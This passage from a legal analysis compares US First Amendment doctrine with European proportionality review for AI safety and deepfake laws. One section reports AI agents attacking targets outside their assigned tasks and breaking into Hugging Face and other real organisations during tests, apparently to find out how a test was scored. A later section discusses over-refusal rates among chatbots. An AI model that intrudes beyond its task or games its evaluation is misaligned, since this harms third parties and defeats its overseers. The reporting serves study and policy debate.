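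The government had no proof that lessons in international law had ever led to an attack. It relied on a finding by Congress that these organisations are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution to them assists those crimes, and on a sworn statement from a State Department official who agreed. Roberts thought this was enough, because officials who deal with foreign threats must often rely on informed judgement instead of firm evidence.

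Breyer dissented in *Holder*, saying nobody had explained how a group could turn a lesson on petitioning the United Nations into violence. He would have required proof that the teacher knew or intended that the lesson would help terrorism. Breyer, the best-known American supporter of proportionality, thus wanted more evidence than the majority in *Holder* and less than the majority in *Brown*. A judge's method of review evidently doesn't determine how much the judge will trust the government.

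An American AI developer could point to two limits in *Holder*. As the Investigative Project on Terrorism reports, Roberts left open whether later applications of the law to speech would be constitutional. He also said the Court was not suggesting that Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organisations.

### *TikTok* and predictions about China

The Supreme Court relied on *Holder* again in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld the law requiring TikTok to leave Chinese ownership or shut down in the United States. Congress feared that China could make ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hand over data on 170 million American users, which China could then use for espionage or blackmail. The government showed that TikTok collected sensitive data, that Chinese law could require ByteDance to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that China had spent years gathering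 information about Americans. It also submitted classified evidence, but the justices said they relied only on the public record.

The evidence concerned China's opportunity and likely motive. In a passage Valeska quotes, the Court conceded that nothing showed China had already used its hold over ByteDance to get the data. It accepted the prediction anyway, because lawmakers dealing with national security need room to act before a threat is certain.

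TikTok's side had proposed milder measures, including storing the data in the United States under outside supervision and restricting transfers abroad. Government negotiators had already considered such an agreement and concluded that they couldn't rely on ByteDance to keep it. The Court accepted their judgement and gave the alternatives much less attention than Valeska thinks intermediate scrutiny requires. After the ruling, the executive branch postponed enforcement for more than a year, which made the danger look less urgent.

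*TikTok* could help the government defend a federal AI law meant to keep a hostile state from obtaining American model weights. The government would again be predicting what a foreign state would do, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess that prediction. The case is less useful for defending the refusal duty, which depends on what a model says. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny only because it accepted data protection as a reason unrelated to content.

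### Whether a state could claim the same deference

A state such as California or New York could not expect judges to defer to it as they deferred to Congress in *Holder* and *TikTok*, because that deference depends partly on the federal government's responsibility for foreign affairs and its access to intelligence. Montana passed its own ban on TikTok in 2023, also citing the danger from China. A federal trial judge, Donald Molloy, blocked the ban before it took effect, ruling that states have no power to make foreign policy and that the ban probably failed intermediate scrutiny. Just over a year later, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal law. The two laws were not identical, and Molloy's ruling was preliminary, but the outcomes give states little reason to expect the same deference.

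A state can still get the milder deference of *Turner*. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court applied *Turner*'s version of intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law and, as Valeska notes, called it "deferential but not toothless". States have long protected residents from fires, epidemics and dangerous products, so a state would do better to defend an AI law as a public safety measure than as national defence. It would still have to persuade the court that the law was content-neutral, or face strict scrutiny, as California did in *Brown*.

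A state could also rely on federal expertise, for example by citing a federal agency's tests of the model. That would work badly if the federal government opposed the state's law, because a judge is unlikely to accept a state's view of national security over the federal government's. The US Justice Department has already joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

### The EU's ban on RT

Within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, EU governments banned broadcasts by several Russian state outlets, including RT France. In *RT France v. Council* (2022), the General Court upheld the ban. Unlike the US government in *TikTok*, the EU openly objected to what the channel broadcast, which it called propaganda in support of the invasion.

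In its proportionality review, the Court found a legal basis for the ban in the EU's sanctions powers and accepted two aims, protecting public order and security in the EU and pressuring Russia to end the war. The EU had submitted broadcasts in which presenters and guests repeated Russian justifications for the invasion, along with evidence that the Russian state controlled the channel. The judges did not require proof that the programmes had changed viewers' opinions or caused unrest. They thought on-screen warnings or banning particular items would work less well, especially for a rolling news channel. They also thought the ban respected the essence of free expression because it was temporary and RT France could still do research, conduct interviews and broadcast outside the EU. EU governments have since renewed the ban repeatedly.

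An American court would almost certainly treat the same ban as viewpoint discrimination, and viewers could rely on *Lamont*.

*RT France* could support an EU ban on a chatbot that a hostile state controlled and used to justify a war. It offers much less support for restricting a private developer whose model might be dangerous, because the General Court relied heavily on state control and a war already under way. The case also shows how deferential proportionality review can be in an emergency, since the judges could have limited the ban at each step of the review but accepted the government's position every time.

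### The evidence a government could file now

The best evidence on biological weapons does not help the government much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reported a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group.

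The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from AI. Combining results from the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from about 0.75 to 2.6 times as likely. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by early October 2026.

In an American case about the refusal duty, a developer would submit this trial as its first evidence, because it tested for the causal link that *Brown* requires and did not clearly find one. A European government could still restrict models, much as the EU departed from its scientific committee's advice in *Pfizer*, if it had equally serious evidence that newer models give more help. Benchmark scores alone might not be enough, since the trial suggests that a model can do well on written biology tests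 without making beginners much better in a laboratory.

The record on computer attacks is stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra, without being told to, attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs by tampering with software the targets used. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs. Two models are not enough to establish the kind of trend that Congress had evidence of in *Turner*, and a developer would point out that the public version has safeguards and that the targets weren't real.

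In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent testing organisation, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

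These incidents show an "actual problem" in *Brown*'s sense, because AI systems caused real intrusions. But they killed nobody, and they provide almost no evidence about pathogens. They also happened during the companies' own tests, not after a public launch or a release of weights. They therefore best support rules on how developers isolate and supervise models during testing, and such rules restrict very little speech. They give some support to a release limit based on a hacking test, since anyone who obtained the weights could run a capable model without the developer's supervision.

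A government could improve its case by repeating the laboratory trial with current models and publishing all the results, including any that weakened its argument. It could also give the law an expiry date, so that lawmakers had to review the evidence before renewing it. The General Court counted it in the RT ban's favour that the ban was temporary, and a similar limit would help an AI law in Europe. It would help less in an American case under strict scrutiny, because under *Brown* the state bears the risk of uncertainty from the day the law takes effect.

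## Vague duties and excessive caution by developers

A government with good evidence of danger can still lose in court if it drafts its law loosely. If developers can't tell which answers are illegal, their safest course is to block everything that might be. American courts have two doctrines against loosely drafted speech laws, vagueness and overbreadth. European courts address this problem partly by asking whether a restriction has a proper legal basis.

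### Vagueness and overbreadth

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't work out what it forbids, or if its wording is so loose that officials can enforce it against anyone they dislike. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by". People disagree about what is annoying, so nobody at a street meeting could know whether they were breaking the law, and a police officer who disliked their politics could arrest them. The doctrine comes from the guarantee of due process, but courts demand more precision when a law affects speech. India's Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015).

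A law can be clear and still be overbroad. A ban on chatbot answers about chemistry would be easy to understand, but it would block answers to far more homework questions than dangerous ones. People usually can't challenge a law on the ground that it would be unconstitutional if applied to someone else. Courts make an exception for speech because people who stay silent out of fear of a law are unlikely to sue.

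A challenger who has done something plainly illegal can still invoke the exception, as in the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen falsely told more than 450 noncitizens that they could become US citizens through "adult adoption" and took nearly $2 million from them. Prosecutors charged him with encouraging illegal immigration, among other crimes. Without claiming that the First Amendment protected his lies, he argued that the law against encouragement also covered innocent remarks, such as telling a tourist that overstaying a visa seldom has serious consequences.

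A federal appeals court agreed with Hansen, but the Supreme Court reversed, seven to two, by reading the law narrowly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a challenger must show realistic unconstitutional applications that greatly outnumber the lawful ones. Hansen had not found one prosecution for protected speech from the previous 70 years.

A developer challenging a new AI law would have no past prosecutions to cite, and the government could ask the court to read a vague phrase narrowly. In federal court, that request is stronger for a federal law than for a state one, because state courts have the final say on what a state law means.

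### Challenging a whole law

A year after *Hansen*, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) made it harder to challenge an entire law before anyone has enforced it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, had sued over Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. The lower courts had focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The justices told those courts to determine everything the laws covered, including services such as direct messaging, and then compare the unconstitutional applications with the rest.

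One provision of Florida's law, for example, forbids platforms from placing a political candidate's posts above or below other posts. In *facial challenge*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis quote Judge Robert Hinkle's finding in June 2026 that obeying this provision is "literally impossible" unless a platform shuts down. Hinkle still refused to rule for either side without a trial, five years after he first blocked the law.

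Some justices would go further. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, Justice Clarence Thomas called challenges to whole laws "fundamentally at odds with Article III", the part of the Constitution that limits federal courts to real disputes (Hudson, 2024).

Such challenges can still succeed. In December 2025 a federal court blocked Arkansas's Act 901, which made social media companies liable for features that led users to buy drugs or develop eating disorders, among other harms. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reported that the judge found the law probably prohibited too much protected speech relative to its legitimate uses.

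Vagueness may now be a more useful argument than a First Amendment challenge, because a judge can find a phrase unclear without first listing every service it might cover. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled again on California's law on online services that children are likely to use, parts of which it had blocked in 2024. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that NetChoice failed to meet the standard for a First Amendment challenge to the law's definition of covered businesses or its rule on estimating users' ages. But the court kept the restrictions on data use and manipulative design blocked because they were probably too vague.

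### Foreseeability in Strasbourg

In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the newspaper argued that the English law of contempt was too uncertain to justify the injunction against its thalidomide article. Judges had developed the law case by case, and the judges who approved the injunction had explained the rule in different ways. The European Court of Human Rights held that a law is clear enough if people can foresee, to a reasonable degree and with legal advice if necessary, the consequences of their actions. It accepted that many laws are unavoidably vague. The court found that contempt law met this standard, and it ruled for the newspaper only because the injunction was unnecessary.

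A large AI company can afford legal advice, so the Strasbourg court would expect it to cope with a good deal of uncertainty about what the law requires. A vague law may therefore pass the first step of proportionality review but fail a later one, when judges ask whether it restricts more speech than it needs to.

### What the EU's top court required of filters

The Court of Justice considered both loose drafting and excessive blocking in *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022). Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform such as YouTube is liable for users' infringing uploads unless it makes "best efforts" to prevent them. Poland argued that platforms could comply only by using automatic filters, which would also block lawful uploads. The Court agreed that large platforms had no practical alternative and that the duty therefore restricted users' freedom of expression.

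The Court still upheld the duty. It said EU lawmakers could use open wording so that the rule would keep pace with changing circumstances, and could let platforms choose their own methods. But it relied on several safeguards:

- Platforms need only make best efforts to stop infringement, but they must not prevent lawful uploads, including quotation and parody.
- Copyright owners must first supply the relevant information about their works.
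- Platforms can't be required to block material if they would have to make their own independent legal assessment to know that it was unlawful.
- Users can complain, and a person must review the decision.

The second and third safeguards would be hard to copy in a refusal duty. A video platform can compare an upload with a film that a studio has identified, but a chatbot writes new text for each question, and nobody has notified the developer that the answer is illegal. The developer must judge for itself whether an explanation of a toxin is ordinary biology or help with a weapon. A regulator could reduce that problem by giving developers a confidential list of the techniques their models must not explain.

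European lawmakers must write protections for lawful speech into the rule itself, whereas an American challenger claiming overbreadth has to prove how much lawful speech the rule endangers.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with unusual precision. State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

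- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, unless its only source is another foundation model. The exclusion covers most answers that merely repeat a textbook.

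The numbers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk set the size of the disaster, but a developer still has to predict whether its model could contribute to one, and experts may disagree about what counts as "expert-level" help. This uncertainty is tolerable because SB 53 doesn't punish a developer for each dangerous answer. A large developer must follow a safety framework that it wrote, so it has good notice of its main duties. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A vagueness challenge to the definition would very probably fail.

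The same definition would be less legally secure if a legislature used it in a duty to refuse certain requests. A developer would have to apply it to each question in a fraction of a second, and a mistake could be illegal. The developer would need examples or technical standards showing which questions it had to refuse to answer.

### "Systemic risk" in the AI Act

The EU's definition is much more open-ended. A systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The computing threshold helps a developer work out whether it has these duties, but not which risks it must reduce.

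*That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi 2025), a report for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, calls the systemic-risk provisions poorly defined and a cause for concern. It still ranks the EU second of six jurisdictions for protecting speech in generative AI. The code of practice makes the duty more predictable by naming specific risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. With that guidance, the definition would probably be precise enough under *Sunday Times* and the case law of the Court of Justice, which tolerates open wording. A fine would be easier to challenge if the European Commission imposed it for a risk to society that neither the Act nor the guidance had identified.

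An American state that copied the definition into a rule on chatbot answers would face a harder test. Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) quotes the data rule that the Ninth Circuit found too vague. The rule barred a business from using a child's data in a way the business "knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Harm to society is at least as hard to identify as harm to one child's well-being.

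### "Reasonable care"

American courts have applied duties of reasonable care in negligence cases for centuries, even though such duties look vague. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1913 that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on "his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Colorado's repealed AI law included a duty of reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination.

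Two Arkansas laws show when the phrase "reasonable care" helps. Act 901 applied if a platform knew, or should have known through reasonable care, that a feature caused one of the listed harms. Act 900 required platforms to ensure that they did nothing to evoke "any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in a child. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge found this part of Act 900 probably too vague. The judge's reasons were that it wasn't limited to addiction to the platform itself, and that a platform could be liable if one child became addicted, even if no reasonable company could have known that would happen.

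A standard of care describes how hard a company must try, but the law must also specify what the company is trying to prevent. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's data rule even though it applied only to businesses that knew, or had reason to know, of the harm. A duty to take reasonable care that a model does not help anyone build a nerve agent would probably be clear enough for American courts, but a duty to take reasonable care of users' well-being probably would not. Act 901 shows that a law covering too much speech may not survive in court, even if it lists the harm and uses a familiar standard.

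### Why developers might block too much

Liability can encourage overblocking. Suppose answering a question is worth one cent to a developer, and an illegal answer carries a penalty of up to $500,000, the maximum for each violation under Minnesota's nudification law. If every violation led to the maximum penalty, the developer would save money by refusing whenever the chance that the answer was illegal exceeded 1 in 50 million. Even if the state punished only one violation in a thousand, the developer would save money by refusing at anything above 1 in 50,000.

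Vague wording makes many harmless answers seem more likely to be illegal, which gives developers a reason to block them. A reasonable-care standard weakens that incentive, because a developer with a good filter can make an occasional mistake without being liable. Competition also discourages overblocking, since customers may leave a chatbot that refuses too often. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warns that developers would block lawful answers, but it offers no measurements to support this.

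### Tests of lawful requests

Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests in English. In 24 requests, they asked for the arguments behind a position, such as the claim that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory, and in the other 40, they asked for a Facebook post promoting a position. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

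| Model (company) | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All requests accepted | All requests, February 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
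| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The researchers chose the requests themselves and sent each one only once, although a model can answer the same request differently on another attempt. The 2024 figures come from older models and fewer requests. Most of these companies have since released newer models.

A count of outright refusals would also miss cases where a model writes the opposite of what it was asked to write. In another chapter of the same report, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University used software to turn news headlines into opinion questions, then asked models for answers and social media posts on both sides. No model refused outright. But when asked for posts answering "no" to questions on 19 issues, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT each wrote "yes" posts 22 percent of the time. When asked for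 "yes" posts, GPT wrote "no" posts 11 percent of the time and DeepSeek 13 percent.

Neither test measures what the refusal duty might do to science. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues deliberately left out illegal content and existential risks, and most of their topics were political. XSTest, an older test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, came closer. It used 250 harmless questions that can sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In 2023, they found that Meta's Llama 2 refused about 38 percent of the questions outright with its standard instructions and about 14 percent without them. The law was the same both times, so the difference came from a company's choice of instructions.

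### Separating law from company policy

The Future of Free Speech results don't show how much of this caution comes from law. xAI and Anthropic are both American companies, yet Grok 4 accepted every request and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 73 percent. Acceptance rates at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rose between the two tests, while the EU was introducing the AI Act. The Act may still have had a chilling effect, because the companies were also retraining their models to refuse less. For example, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Meta's claim that refusals on debated topics fell from 7 percent in Llama 3.3 to below 2 percent in Llama 4.

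The clearest sign that law affects what models refuse comes from China. Only models from DeepSeek and Alibaba refused to set out arguments, and every such refusal concerned a topic sensitive in China, such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen massacre. Chinese law requires AI services to respect official ideology, so law is a likely cause. But this is direct political censorship, and it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a vague safety duty in a democracy.

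A better study would send the same lawful requests to the same model, from places with and without a new law, before and after it took effect. It would also include requests on subjects the law doesn't cover, to detect general changes in the model. Minnesota's nudification ban offered a good opportunity because it took effect in August 2026 and the Eighth Circuit suspended it two months later. Researchers could have sent image generators requests from Minnesota and neighbouring Wisconsin for lawful swimwear pictures of consenting adults. If refusals had risen only in Minnesota in August and fallen after the suspension, the law would have been the most likely reason.

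This method would miss the effect if a company applied its most cautious policy everywhere. Researchers could then compare companies covered by the law with similar companies that aren't, or look for internal records that explain why engineers changed a filter. Such records rarely become public outside a lawsuit. The Council of Europe notes that several groups now track harmful AI incidents, but that a considerable gap remains in monitoring undue restrictions on expression.

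## Election deepfake laws in the United States and Europe

American states and the EU have both passed laws on deepfakes of politicians, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened. Because these laws address the same problem, they allow the closest comparison of proportionality review and US free speech doctrine. Most of the American laws prohibit certain deepfakes before an election, and federal judges have struck down or partly blocked the bans in California, Hawaii and Montana. The EU instead requires deepfakes to be labeled, and no EU court appears to have ruled on that requirement yet.

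### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). Newsom signed two bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the law firm that represents Kohls.

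The first law, AB 2839, prohibited people from distributing deepfakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and deepfakes of election officials or voting equipment likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a deepfake could sue for damages. Satirists could avoid liability only by adding a prominent label.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, had joined the case. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out certain topics. He also found viewpoint discrimination, since a deepfake that flattered a candidate remained legal. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, and mentioned robocalls in a voice like President Biden's that had told people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire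 primary. But he thought the state could have protected elections by less restrictive means:

- existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright
- a ban on false statements about when, where or how to vote
- a ban on falsehoods that actually obstruct or intimidate voters
- a right to sue only for candidates who had suffered harm
- fact-checking and public education

California's expert said that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to correct them. The challengers' expert replied that Grok and X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, already flag misinformation on a large scale. Under strict scrutiny, California had to prove that these tools don't work as well as a ban, so Mendez didn't have to find that they do.

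He also rejected the label requirement for satire. The label would have filled the screen on many videos, and he thought any compulsory disclaimer on a parody "would kill the joke".

The second law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label certain deepfakes within 72 hours (Weaver, 2026, *Brief of Professor Russell L. Weaver as Amicus Curiae*). Weaver, a law professor who supports the challengers, points out that a platform risked a penalty for leaving an illegal post up but not for removing a lawful one. A cautious platform would therefore have removed lawful posts as well as illegal ones.

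Mendez also struck down AB 2655, but he relied on section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* reports that he declined to rule on the free speech arguments. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the parties filed briefs on AB 2655 in early 2026. The appeals court could therefore decide the case without considering the First Amendment. It had not ruled by August 2026.

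### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's law covered realistic deepfakes that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure. From February until the November general election in every election year, it banned distributing one "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. A first offence was normally a petty misdemeanour. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics on social media, sued. O'Brien wanted to share an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

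In its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Act 191 on 30 January, three days before the law's restrictions were due to resume. Judge Shanlyn Park applied strict scrutiny and, like Mendez, accepted that the state had a compelling interest. She listed similar alternatives, including corrections by the state, campaigns to teach people to spot deepfakes, and existing state law, which already prohibits knowingly spreading false information about the time or place of voting.

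Hawaii's expert agreed that better media literacy helps people recognise deepfakes, but said that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park replied by quoting *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court's decision on pregnancy clinics, which said that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". The legislative record didn't show that the state had considered any alternative before passing the law.

Park also found Act 191 overbroad and vague. A lawyer for the state conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person. Fault requirements usually help a speech law survive review, but this one weakened Act 191 because people had to estimate how a post would affect voters, and nearly all campaign speech is meant to change how people vote.

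Hawaii's law required a disclaimer to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters as large as the largest text, and anyone who altered an existing picture had to cite the original. Supporters still thought the burden was small. The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* quotes the political scientist Danny de Gracia, who wrote that labels would not leave the Babylon Bee "seriously inconvenienced".

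### Montana and Minnesota

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, restricts deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes the mailers that led to a lawsuit over the law. Bartel, a former state legislator, and his political committee had used AI to show candidates holding pride flags, as a comment on bills the candidates had supported. Another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Candidates and their allies complained to the state.

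Montana's election regulator later conceded that the mailers were protected satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. The challengers still pursued their lawsuit, and in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred Montana from enforcing the law against them. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* reports that she thought the law probably violated the First Amendment, partly because of its exceptions for satire and parody. She left it in force for everyone else because the Supreme Court has restricted orders that protect people outside a lawsuit.

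Watters's reported reasons concern those exceptions rather than whether a less restrictive measure was available. They suggest a difficulty for legislators, since California and Hawaii lost partly because their laws covered satire, while Montana exempted satire and the exemption counted against it. One likely reason the exemption hurt Montana is that officials have to judge what a picture means before they can decide whether it is satire.

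Minnesota's law is still in force. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election intending to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The person must know that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is. X Corp., which runs X, sued under the First Amendment and section 230. The judge put the constitutional claims on hold until an appeals court ruled in a related case, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). She later dismissed the section 230 claim because X had not shown that it faced enforcement, Bloomberg Law's *X's Preemption Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails* reports.

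Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, had brought the related case. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law while that case was pending, because Franson had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). None of these rulings decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. Minnesota requires proof that the person intended to harm a candidate or influence the election, whereas Hawaii required only recklessness about such effects. But every campaigner intends to influence an election, so Minnesota's intent requirement may not narrow its law much.

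### Labels in the EU

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make or alter a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The duty covers images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

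A lighter rule applies to work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Its maker must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Kohls earns money from his videos, so the duty would probably apply to him if he worked in the EU. He could mention the AI voice in a caption or the closing credits. Calling the video a parody, as he did, might not be enough, because that doesn't tell viewers the voice is artificial.

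If someone challenged the labelling duty, the Court of Justice would apply the Charter's proportionality test. The EU could argue that a label is milder than a ban and that the rule for satire answers Mendez's objection. Suitability is harder to show, because people who want to deceive voters will leave the label off, and honest creators will do most of the labelling. The duty would probably still survive, since it gives authorities a reason to fine professional deceivers and places little burden on everyone else. Its main weakness is the word "evidently", because the best parodies look real at first and a satirist can't be sure that an official will recognise them as satire.

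A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Paid political advertisements must disclose their sponsor, the election they relate to and whether they target particular groups. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data for targeting. It doesn't require advertisements to be true, so it leaves the accuracy of campaign deepfakes to other laws. Although the regulation doesn't prohibit any message, Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, and candidates lost two of their largest channels for paid speech.

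A 2018 French law is closer to the American bans. It lets a judge order the removal of false claims that could distort a national vote, if someone is spreading them deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The judge must decide within 48 hours. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law but required both the falsity and the risk to the vote to be obvious. In the first case, in 2019, two politicians asked a Paris court to order Twitter to remove a post in which the interior minister said protesters had attacked a hospital. The court refused because the minister had exaggerated a real event and the risk to the election wasn't obvious.

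### Election falsehoods in Strasbourg

*Salov v. Ukraine* (2005) concerned a printed forgery similar to a deepfake. During the 1999 presidential election, Sergey Salov, a lawyer representing one of the candidates, passed around a few copies of a forged edition of the parliamentary newspaper, which reported that the incumbent, Leonid Kuchma, had died. A Ukrainian court gave Salov a suspended five-year prison sentence for interfering with voters' rights, and he lost his licence to practise law.

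The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Salov. He had not written the story, the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he knew it was false, and very few people had seen his copies. The judges said Article 10 does not prohibit people from passing on information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. They also thought the penalty was far too severe.

*Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) concerned a local election candidate who published a booklet criticising local officials. Polish election law required courts to decide complaints about false campaign material within 24 hours. The courts judged his claims to be lies, stopped him from distributing the booklet and ordered him to apologise and pay money to charity. The Strasbourg court found a violation of his freedom of expression because the Polish courts had not properly examined whether his claims had any factual basis. It had also ruled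 for the speaker in *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007), but accepted in that case that quick procedures can help keep an election fair.

The European Court of Human Rights sometimes rules against the speaker. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), it accepted an order requiring a journalist to correct false information he had published during a local campaign.

Cases on newer forms of disinformation have only just reached the European Court of Human Rights. Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the court's decisions, described *Bradshaw v. United Kingdom* (2025) as a novel case on disinformation and Russian election interference. Former members of parliament complained that Britain had done too little about the interference. The court found no violation and left governments considerable freedom to choose their response, without having to decide how far they could restrict speech.

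### The same deepfake under both methods

The table applies these laws and rulings to four examples. The entries are predictions, since few courts have faced such facts.

| Example | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| A parody advertisement with a candidate's AI voice | Legal, and a state probably can't require a large label | Legal with a discreet disclosure |
| A fake picture of a candidate, sent to one friend as a joke | Legal | No label needed for personal use, and a heavy penalty would probably violate Article 10 |
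| A fake election official announcing the wrong voting date | A state can probably ban it | A state can probably ban it |
| A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, which its maker spreads to millions on the eve of the vote | The candidate can sue for defamation, but a broad ban on such videos would probably fail | A proportionate penalty would probably be upheld |

The methods differ most for someone who forges a video, knows it is false and reaches millions of people. *Salov* offers that person little help. Under Mendez's and Park's reasoning, a court could strike down a broad statute because it also threatens satirists, and even the forger could benefit. A narrower American law might cover the forger, but no court has yet approved one.

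The methods also differ on mild labeling requirements. Mendez cited the Ninth Circuit's statement in *X Corp.* that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A state that copied the EU's rule for satire would therefore face the same test as one that banned deepfakes. A European court could treat the label's small size as a reason to uphold the law.

But Act 191 would probably have failed proportionality review too. A law that threatens criminal penalties for private messages would be hard to defend as necessary, and Ukraine lost *Salov* partly because so few people saw the forged newspaper.

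### What the cases suggest about AI safety law

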